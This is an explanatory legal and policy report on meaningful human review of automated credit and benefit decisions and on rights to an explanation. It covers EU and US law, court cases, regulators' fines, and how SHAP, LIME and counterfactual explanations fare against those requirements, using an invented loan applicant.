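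Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why a reviewer's intentions matter. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when they didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and, according to the EDPS, had the power and understanding to overrule them. But management rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review. A loan officer whose bonus depends on a low default rate has a similar reason to check approvals closely but not refusals.

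The EDPS also describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in which participants tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Training them to read scores better would not solve that problem.

### How much of the model the reviewer must understand

The Dutch regulator expects reviewers to know in general terms how the algorithm reaches its results, which facts it uses, and some basic statistics. Without this, it argues, they would have to redo the whole assessment to know how much weight to give the output. When a decision requires more expertise than one person is likely to have, the regulator suggests a team in which the people who decide the cases work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm.

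Reviewers also need context to interpret a number. The regulator's example is a risk score of 0.5, which means nothing to a reviewer who doesn't know how it compares with other scores. The loan officer should see what the 14% measures, along with the cutoff and the average applicant's score. The order of information matters too, because people tend to hold on to whatever they see first, and a red warning at the top of a file influences the officer before they read the rest. The regulator suggests that reviewers sometimes decide a case before seeing the algorithm's result. Doing so also shows whether they have an independent view to contribute.

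An objection to this kind of review dates from 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The EDPS quotes Bainbridge's conclusion that this check is impossible, because the person can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

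The objection is convincing if the loan officer has to predict defaults better than the model from the same file, but the six questions don't require that. An officer who can't do so can still find out whether a payment arrived on time, or whether the lender tested the model on only 50 similar people. The objection does apply when the records are correct, the track record is long and the officer has nothing to add. The officer can then confirm that the lender followed its policy, but has no separate grounds for believing that this applicant would default.

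### Six kinds of explanation

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre for data science and AI, on guidance about explaining decisions made with AI. One part of it, *What goes into an explanation?*, divides explanations into six kinds. The guidance is mainly about what to tell the affected person, but it also covers staff who use a system and auditors who check it. For the loan officer, the six kinds would provide the following:

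| Kind of explanation | What the loan officer would learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | How the two problems together produced the score |
| Responsibility | Who maintains the model, and who can review or correct a decision |
| Data | Which records the model used for this applicant, and where they came from |
| Fairness | Whether the lender checked that a short history isn't standing in for recent immigration |
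| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the model is |
| Impact | What a refusal may do to the applicant, and how the lender monitors such effects |

The ICO also distinguishes explanations of the process from explanations of the outcome. A validation report mostly explains the process. The officer needs both, because a careful process can still be given a false record of a missed payment.

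None of the six kinds of explanation directly supplies a fact that the model was not given. The data explanation helps indirectly, since someone who knows what the model used can notice what is missing. The rationale explanation should also show how a statistical result takes account of the circumstances of the person the decision is about. If a reviewer played a meaningful part in the decision, the ICO expects the organisation to explain how and why the reviewer reached their judgement. An officer whose only reason was the score could add nothing to that explanation.

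### When European law treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

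If a loan officer meaningfully reviews an application before the lender refuses it, the decision is not solely automated, and the ban in Article 22 doesn't apply. EU guidelines quoted by the Dutch regulator say that organisations can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". If the lender is allowed to automate the refusal, the applicant can ask for a human review afterwards.

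In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how much a score can determine. SCHUFA is a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

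The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay, and that SCHUFA calculated this probability automatically. It also found that the score had a significant effect because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was inadequate.

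The judges were also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank usually couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. The CJEU added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a breach can occur even if nobody invokes it.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, notes that the score counted as a decision because of the referring court's factual finding about how banks used it. A lender that often approved people with low scores after looking at other evidence would be in a different position. The ruling gave no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes too strong.

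The court also did not have to decide what happens when careful reviewers agree with the score. Suppose two banks each refuse 99% of applicants with low scores. At one, officers check the records, look for missing facts and rarely find a reason to disagree. At the other, they sign without looking. The judgment's reasoning about banks that draw strongly on a score could cover both, but the guidelines' warning against token gestures suggests treating them differently.

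The loan officer's employer calculates its own scores, so no separate agency is involved. The question for this lender is whether the officer plays a real part in the refusal. The EDPS, without offering a legal interpretation, suggests that, as a precaution, organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were operating on its own and design the oversight accordingly.

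### The Uber fine and reviews in name only

On August 17, 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 under the GDPR. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The regulator found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had also told drivers too little about these decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations.

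Uber disputes part of this account. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, quotes the company's claim that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions. Uber told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a person reviewed any permanent deactivation for fraud, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that low ratings led to 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on October 8.

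The French regulator, which worked on the case with the Dutch one, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the finding rested on "the complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore doesn't settle how much review would have been enough. If Uber persuades the courts that people did look at some of these cases, the courts may have to decide whether those reviews were meaningful.

An earlier case against Uber comes closer to an answer. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case manually. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, a summary of the judgment, reports that Uber had not shown that these investigations were much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the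 team contacted a suspended driver and used the conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent.

The lower court had accepted Uber's account of its reviews, according to Fountain Court, the London chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. The appeal court required Uber to support that account with evidence. But the dispute was about the drivers' right to information, and the result depended on each driver's case. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that three drivers succeeded on this point and a fourth did not.

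For the lender, a written policy that an officer reviews every refusal would be weak evidence by itself. A record of what the officer opened, whom they contacted and what they concluded would be much stronger, as would examples of refusals that officers reversed. The EDPS recommends that outside auditors check how far reviewers depend on a system. One such audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Like an override rate, that figure doesn't show whether the police checked the recommendations before following them.

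The Dutch regulator published final guidelines on meaningful intervention in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The regulator's guidelines give organisations a practical standard, but courts will still decide what the GDPR requires.

### Four other legal tests

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems, which include most tools for scoring people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse the output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These oversight duties remain even when a person makes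 every final decision, whereas meaningful review can take a decision outside the GDPR's ban on automated decisions. The duties were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2027.

California's privacy regulations define human involvement most precisely. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the model's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. This definition covers much of the list of six questions, although it doesn't explicitly mention time or the model's record with similar cases. If any of the three requirements isn't met, the state's rules for automated decisions can apply. Businesses that already use automated decision technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply. California's privacy law exempts personal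 data covered by federal financial privacy law, so many lending decisions fall outside these rules.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22, and the ICO notes that the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further. It allows more automated decisions than EU law does, as long as the organisation provides safeguards, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. A British lender whose officers only sign what the model recommends may therefore be allowed to continue, but their signatures can't replace the safeguards.

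An officer who reads and understands the list of reasons for the 14% score but signs without opening the credit record would probably fail California's test, because the record is relevant information. The result under the British test is more arguable, because the officer has thought about the output but the refusal still comes entirely from profiling.

France's Constitutional Council held in Decision 2018-765 DC that a public authority must control its algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. An authority therefore can't use an algorithm as the sole basis for an individual decision if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. A benefits agency could avoid this ban by freezing its model and approving each new version, but it would still fail the explanation requirement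 if nobody could explain how the frozen model treated a claimant. The ruling doesn't apply to a private lender.

### Cigna's batch-signed denials

A qualified person with full authority can sign a decision without reviewing it. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were signing denials in batches without opening patients' files. A system called PxDx compared claims with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for each diagnosis, and sent those that didn't match to the doctors for denial. Internal records reportedly showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, with an average of 1.2 seconds spent on each.

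Cigna disputed the report. The company said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for routine claims, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment.

In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California, alleging that it had denied insurance claims without the individual medical review that their health plans and state law required. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their legal claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage, a judge decides whether the allegations, if true, could support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish that the doctors had failed to review the files.

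PxDx compares codes and doesn't predict anything, so a doctor could easily have understood why it flagged a claim. The doctor needed information from the patient's file, such as a symptom or an earlier test result that justified the procedure. If ProPublica's figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 denials, while spending two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours.

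## What reasons does European law require, and what does failure cost?

Suppose the applicant who scored 14% lives in the European Union and asks the lender why it refused the loan. If the refusal was fully automated, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation doesn't define that phrase, and national courts read it differently. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court thought it enough to disclose how much each factor counts across all cases, without explaining the individual result. A dispute over a cheap phone contract then brought the question to the CJEU.

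### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman the court calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

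The agency had told CK little beyond a score and a statement that certain social and demographic facts about her had "equal weighting". The information it sent also showed that she had very good credit, although the profile behind the refusal rated her a bad risk for €10 a month. In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had broken the law. The ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had already done enough.

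CK challenged the city's decision, and the Vienna court that heard her case asked an expert what the agency still had to disclose. The expert listed four items as a minimum:

- the personal data that the agency had turned into factors, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that the agency gave CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

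To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. A disclosure like this from the invented lender would let the applicant redo the sum 4 + 2 + 4 + 4.

### What the court considers meaningful

The CJEU ruled on February 27, 2025 that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for them. The court reasoned that the right is meant to let people give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't properly do without understanding the reasons. A company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form.

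Giving the applicant a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation does not meet this standard. But the court also held that complexity doesn't release a company from its duty to explain, so a lender can't justify giving no explanation by saying that nobody understands the mathematics.

The court did not adopt the expert's list as a general minimum. Other parts of CK's right of access let her see the data the agency held about her and the profile it created for the phone operator. The agency must also explain why that profile differed from the favourable result it had sent her. This matters for any organisation that calculates one score to make its decision and another to show the person.

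For profiling of this kind, the CJEU suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It left the national court to decide whether that would be transparent and intelligible enough. The CJEU interprets EU law and the national court then decides the case, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). CK had won a final ruling in 2019, but more than five years later the Vienna court still had to determine what the agency must tell her.

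### When the explanation contains a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests in each case. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data.

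The applicant may still never see the formula, but a judge who has it can compare it with the company's letter and find, for example, that the letter leaves out an input. This protects the applicant only if the judge has enough technical help. The Vienna court needed an expert even to decide what to ask for.

### Germany's SCHUFA judgments

On October 21, 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the CJEU's ruling to four cases against the credit agency SCHUFA. The CJEU had already treated SCHUFA's scores as automated decisions when lenders draw strongly on them. The claimants wanted SCHUFA to explain scores it had listed in letters to them in 2023.

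The lawyer Pfitzer (2026) describes one of these letters in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*. It listed every score that SCHUFA had sent to businesses over the previous 12 months, with ratings for categories such as past payment problems and length of credit history. The man's estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% across inquiries from the same bank, and the letter didn't explain why.

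A higher court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to reveal the weights of its most influential criteria and explain how informative the score was. The Federal Court of Justice set those orders aside and sent the cases back, so SCHUFA won all four appeals. But *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the written reasons are much less favourable to the company than the result.

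The judges held that people can demand an explanation of a score only if it significantly affected them, meaning that a business relied heavily on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Dresden court had wrongly treated that reliance as irrelevant. SCHUFA says it shows another score, the "base score", only to the person concerned. If so, the right does not cover it.

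A refused applicant can rarely find out how a bank made its decision, so the judges made the link between score and refusal easier to prove. The applicant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that an adverse decision followed at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was the main reason for the decision, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on that. Pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves isn't enough, because that duty doesn't show how much weight a bank gives the score in practice. Six regional appeal courts had required applicants to prove more.

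If the right applies, SCHUFA's 2023 letter was inadequate. The company must explain how it arrives at each category's rating and weighs the categories against one another. It must also explain obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores for the same person. The judges rejected the general claim that such explanations would reveal a trade secret, and repeated that even a real trade secret must be weighed against the applicant's interests.

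The lawyer Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people can now learn how the scoring system works only after it has harmed them. The criticism is fair for someone who wants to know how SCHUFA weighs their record before they apply for a flat. That person can still see and correct their stored data, because this right doesn't depend on a refusal. The applicant with the false missed payment could have found the error before applying, but couldn't have learned how much it would count.

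According to Pfitzer, however, the court held that the GDPR gives no right to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. On that reading, the 14% applicant could demand to know how two problems on a credit record produced the score, but not to see the evidence that about 14% of similar borrowers default. That evidence matters at least as much to whether the refusal was right. A new section on scoring in Germany's data protection act took effect on November 20, 2026, and may change what applicants there can demand.

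### Two newer rights to an explanation

If the loan officer properly reviews the 14% score before refusing, the decision isn't solely automated, and Article 15(1)(h) doesn't guarantee an explanation of the model. EU lawmakers have since created two rights that also apply when a person makes the final decision.

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, which Górski notes is a much lower threshold than the GDPR's. The consumer can demand that the lender clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and ask for a review. Another part of Article 18 limits the assessment to relevant and accurate financial information that is proportionate to the loan.

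Directives take effect through national legislation. According to a briefing by the Austrian Parliament, member states had to adopt this legislation by November 20, 2025 and must apply it from November 20, 2026. Germany adopted its *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) on May 12, almost six months after the adoption deadline but before it had to apply.

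Article 86 of the AI Act covers credit and most other uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including decisions about welfare benefits and jobs.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Someone whom a solely automated decision significantly affects | A consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing | Someone whom a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects, and who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
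| Who must answer | Whoever made the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The organisation that used the system |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Applies from | May 2018 | November 20, 2026 | August 2, 2026 in the original Act |

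*Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Clyde & Co, gave August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 86, but that date is uncertain. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties that EU lawmakers postponed to December 2027, but it relies on the same definition of a high-risk system. An applicant who invokes it before December 2027 should therefore expect a dispute over whether it can be enforced yet.

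Lawyers also disagree about how much Article 86 adds for loan applicants, because it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, since the directive covers the same ground. Clyde & Co, who compare it only with the GDPR, argue that the right to an account of the AI system's role goes further than existing rights. The words "to the extent" support a middle position, in which Article 86 fills whatever gaps the directive leaves. Article 86 matters more to a benefit claimant whose caseworker reviewed a model's recommendation, because the directive covers only credit and the GDPR right may not apply.

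The directive may cause trouble for lenders that buy their scores from an agency. The applicant can demand an explanation from the bank, but the bank may know little about how the agency calculated the score. Górski observes that when several companies share responsibility for a model, each may understand only its own part. Such a bank would need a contract that requires the agency to supply reasons specific to each case.

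### Would SHAP values or a counterfactual be enough?

Neither court has ruled on the output of a particular explanation tool, but their requirements can be applied to the applicant who scored 14%. The lender could send either the SHAP values (6 points for the missed payment, 4 for the short history) or the two counterfactuals (a score of 6% without the missed payment, 8% with a longer history).

| What the courts ask for | SHAP values | Counterfactuals |
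|---|---|---|
| Which data the lender used | Shows both facts | Shows both facts, though in a larger model it can leave out others that counted |
| How the data led to the result | Divides up a gap between the applicant and a comparison that the lender chose | Shows that the refusal depended on having both problems, but not how the lender weighs them |
| A form that a layperson understands | Only after someone puts the numbers into words | Yes |
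| Help in contesting the decision | Shows which records to check | Also shows that an error in either record would reverse the refusal |
| Why the same person received different scores | Possibly, if only the data changed between them | Not without further work |

The bare SHAP values would probably not be enough. An applicant who reads "missed payment: 6" doesn't learn that the number is a comparison with someone who has neither problem, or that the lender's cutoff is 10%. The counterfactuals do better, and the CJEU has cautiously supported them, but the German judges also want to know how the agency weighs its categories. Telling the applicant that they would have passed with one fewer late payment doesn't explain those weights.

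The requirement to describe what the company "actually applied" is harder to meet with methods that only approximate a model. In Blattner and Spiess's tests on complex credit models, LIME did little better than a random choice. A letter based on LIME's output could clearly explain a decision but give the wrong reasons, and so describe a procedure that the lender never used. Counterfactuals avoid this problem because the lender runs the altered record through the real model.

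For this applicant, the lender could write: "We refuse loans when we estimate the risk of default at more than 10%. We estimate yours at 14% because your credit history is short and you recently missed a payment. Borrowers with both problems have defaulted more often than either problem alone would suggest. If you had only one of these problems, we would have approved your loan." The letter should also identify the missed payment and the account dates so that the applicant can check them. It would meet most of the tests in the table without a formula or a SHAP value.

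Such a letter is easy to write because the invented model is readable. A lender with hundreds of inputs would have to group them, explain how each group generally affects decisions, and then give the reasons and counterfactuals for this applicant. It would also have to test whether those reasons match the model's behaviour near the cutoff.

Researchers have begun to compare explanation methods systematically with legal requirements. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the Act's provisions into required properties, such as faithfulness, robustness and low complexity, and ranks methods by how well they meet them. The ranking can help a lender choose a tool, but two SHAP tools can perform very differently on the same credit model, so a good ranking for the method is weak evidence about the explanation in an applicant's letter.

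### Explaining the score or defending the refusal

Górski thinks the search for a compliant explanation tool is misguided. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. SHAP and LIME belong to the context of discovery, but a consumer who wants to challenge a refusal needs a justification. Górski argues that the right to an explanation becomes a "regulatory fiction" if lenders meet their duty by sending technical output that nobody can use.

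The directive's wording gives this reading some support, since it requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. Górski also cites European guidelines on automated decisions that give it some support, under which organisations should explain why the data they use is relevant, how they built the profile and how they use it to decide. An applicant could then learn why the lender considers a short credit history relevant.

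The CJEU's judgment supports part of the argument, because the court also rejected raw formulas and tied the right to the person's ability to contest the decision. But the court requires an account of what the company actually did. A lender that refused someone because of their postcode could write a persuasive justification based on income, and the applicant would then contest the wrong reason. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with logical rules to guard against mistakes. Those drafts could also give a persuasive reason that differs from the real one.

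The German judgments are a bigger obstacle to Górski's reading of the GDPR. To justify a refusal based on a prediction, the lender has to show that there is good reason to believe the prediction. If applicants have no right to evidence that the model is scientifically sound, they can get a faithful account of the score without the most important part of the justification. The directive's reference to the "risks" of automated processing might let them ask for that evidence, depending on how courts interpret the word.

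### What regulators have charged for silence

The fines so far concern companies that gave applicants almost no explanation. Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023 after a customer complained that it had automatically refused him a credit card. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Deutsche Kreditbank*, which identifies the bank, reports that the customer had a good credit history and a high income. The bank refused his request for the reasons and basis for the decision, which made it harder to challenge. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes the commissioner, Meike Kamp, as saying that companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner".

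Hamburg's authority announced a similar fine of €492,000 on September 30, 2025. A financial company had automatically rejected credit card applications from several people with good credit. When they asked why, it sent a reply that the privacy blog datenschutz notizen calls boilerplate. Clyde & Co report that the company's cooperation with the authority significantly reduced the fine.

Neither case involved an honest but imperfect explanation, such as SHAP values calculated against a poorly chosen baseline. A lender can infer from the two cases that giving no reasons, or only standard text, is unlawful, but not how good its reasons have to be.

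Austria's regulator imposed a different penalty in September 2025. According to datenschutz notizen, a consumer applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed the contract and then rejected it about a minute later because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The regulator found that no person had been involved. It banned KSV1870 from calculating scores about this consumer for automated decisions without their consent. It allowed the supplier's automated check as necessary for the contract, but reprimanded the supplier for explaining it poorly.

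The GDPR permits fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The German fines were small compared with that maximum, and tiny compared with the €825 million that Uber is appealing. They may also be small compared with the cost of complying. If an officer who earns €30 an hour needs 20 minutes to write a proper explanation, 30,000 explanations cost €300,000. A bank that expects a fine of that size less than once in every 30,000 ignored requests would save money by ignoring them, unless it also counts legal fees, lost customers and the risk that a regulator orders it to stop using the score.

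## What reasons does United States law require, and what does failure cost?

United States law gives people no general right to an explanation like the one in the GDPR. Lenders, employers and public bodies follow separate rules, and the rules for lenders are the most detailed. If the applicant who scored 14% lives in the United States, the lender must give reasons for refusing the loan, even if a loan officer reviewed the file carefully.

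Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history showing that lawmakers wanted refused applicants to learn the reason, for example that they had changed jobs too recently, and not only that they did not meet the lender's standards. Someone who knows the reason can correct a mistake or improve their record. Lawmakers also expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions.

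### What a refusal notice must contain

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B and its official commentary. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a written refusal must identify the lender and its federal regulator and include a statement about the ban on discrimination. It must also either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days.

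The lender's reasons must be specific and include every principal one. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the CFPB's official commentary, limits reason codes to factors that the lender actually scored. It also requires the lender to name the real factor even if its connection to repayment is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car.

The law sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

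The central part of a lawful notice to the 14% applicant could be: "We have refused your application for a personal loan. Our principal reasons are a recent missed payment and length of credit history."

This version would be unlawful: "We have refused your application because you did not reach a qualifying score on our credit scoring system." It is true, but Regulation B expressly treats such a statement as insufficient. Other notices fail less obviously:

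| Reason given | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Length of credit history" | It omits the missed payment, without which the lender would have approved the loan |
| "Insufficient income" | The invented lender's model does not score income |
| "Credit record" | It is too vague to show the applicant which entries to check |

The lawful notice leaves out the 14% estimate, the 10% cutoff and the interaction between the two problems. It would probably not satisfy the European courts, which want to know how the data led to the result. But it shows the applicant which two records to check, and the lender has to send it even if the applicant doesn't complain.

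A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender relies on a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. That disclosure can't replace the reasons ECOA requires, because the factors that lowered someone's credit score may not be the reasons this lender refused them.

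### When the lender does not know the reasons

A model with 300 inputs may score all of them, so the requirement to name factors "actually scored" rules out very little, and the lender still has to work out which ones were principal. The commentary suggests comparing the applicant with either applicants who barely passed or all applicants, but it accepts any method that gives substantially similar results.

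This advice works for a scorecard that gives each factor its own points. In the invented lender's model, the 4 points for having both problems come from neither factor alone, and the commentary doesn't explain how to divide them. In a complex model, most of the score may come from such combinations. Blattner and Spiess found that even good explanation tools often name different inputs, so two lenders with the same model could send the same applicant different reasons.

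The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods was no defence. A footnote added that lenders had to be able to validate post-hoc explanations, because these only approximate a model. The CFPB thought validation might be impossible for some models.

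The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that a lender cannot simply tick the closest reason on the checklist in Regulation B's sample form. If a model refused someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender thought that profession predicted low earnings. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop. In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had cut credit limits partly because customers used pawn shops and nightclubs.

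The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The agency gave general reasons in its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It wanted to issue guidance only where doing so reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting back its enforcement. It did not argue that either circular had misread the law, and it left open the possibility of restoring some of the documents.

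Even after the withdrawal, a lender cannot excuse a failure to give specific reasons by saying that its model is too complicated. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that trains consumers' lawyers, points out that the statute, the regulation and the official commentary did not change (NCLC 2025). It also argues that courts can still adopt the circulars' reasoning if they find it persuasive. This seems right on the central point, because the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and has no exception for complicated models. The circulars' more detailed points are less secure. A lender could now argue that a reasonable approximation of the principal reasons is enough, and a court would have to decide whether such an approximation "accurately" describes the factors, as the commentary requires.

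### When a loan officer also reviews the file

The source of the reasons depends on how the lender combines the score with human judgement. The commentary covers three arrangements:

| How the refusal came about | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed on the score | The factors in the score |
| The applicant passed on the score, but an officer refused | The factors the officer reviewed |
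| The score fell in a middle band, and an officer decided | Both |

Suppose the invented lender sends every applicant above 10% to an officer who is free to approve them. This resembles the third arrangement, so the notice may need to include the officer's own reasons. If the officer refused partly because the applicant's new job seemed insecure, a notice generated from the model alone would omit that reason. The officer therefore has to record what they considered. If the officer signs without reading, they have no reasons of their own to add, and a notice based on the score would be accurate.

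Regulation B also limits how far a lender can rely on statistics. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* requires a lender that considers credit history to look at any information the applicant presents to show that the history is misleading. The 14% applicant could ask the lender to consider a hospital letter explaining that an emergency caused the late payment. The lender doesn't have to change its decision, but a system that cannot take in the letter would not comply.

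The rule on income from part-time work, pensions and public assistance is stricter. A lender may count such income in full without checking it. To discount the income as unreliable, the lender must look at the applicant's actual circumstances, not group statistics. A model that automatically discounted part-time wages would break this rule even if part-time workers defaulted more often.

### What a bad notice can cost

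A refused applicant can sue for any violation of ECOA, including a bad notice. The applicant can recover the actual loss plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages, under the statute as reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1691e. Civil liability*. In a class action, punitive damages are limited to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less, according to FindLaw. A successful applicant can also recover legal costs. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) put the time limit for suing at five years, up from two.

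Actual loss may be hard to prove. Suppose the missed payment on the applicant's record was a clerical error, but the notice mentioned only a low score. The applicant never checked the record and borrowed $10,000 elsewhere at an interest rate 8 percentage points higher, which cost about $800 in extra interest in the first year. A notice that cited the missed payment might have prevented that loss. But if the missed payment was real, the lender would have refused the loan anyway, and the inadequate notice may have cost the applicant very little.

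The class action limit makes widespread violations relatively cheap. If a lender worth $20 million sent defective notices to 10,000 people, punitive damages could not exceed 1% of its worth, or $200,000, which is $20 per person. A bank worth $50 million or more would face at most $50 per person for the same violation. Actual damages have no such limit, but losses may differ from person to person, which makes them harder to claim together.

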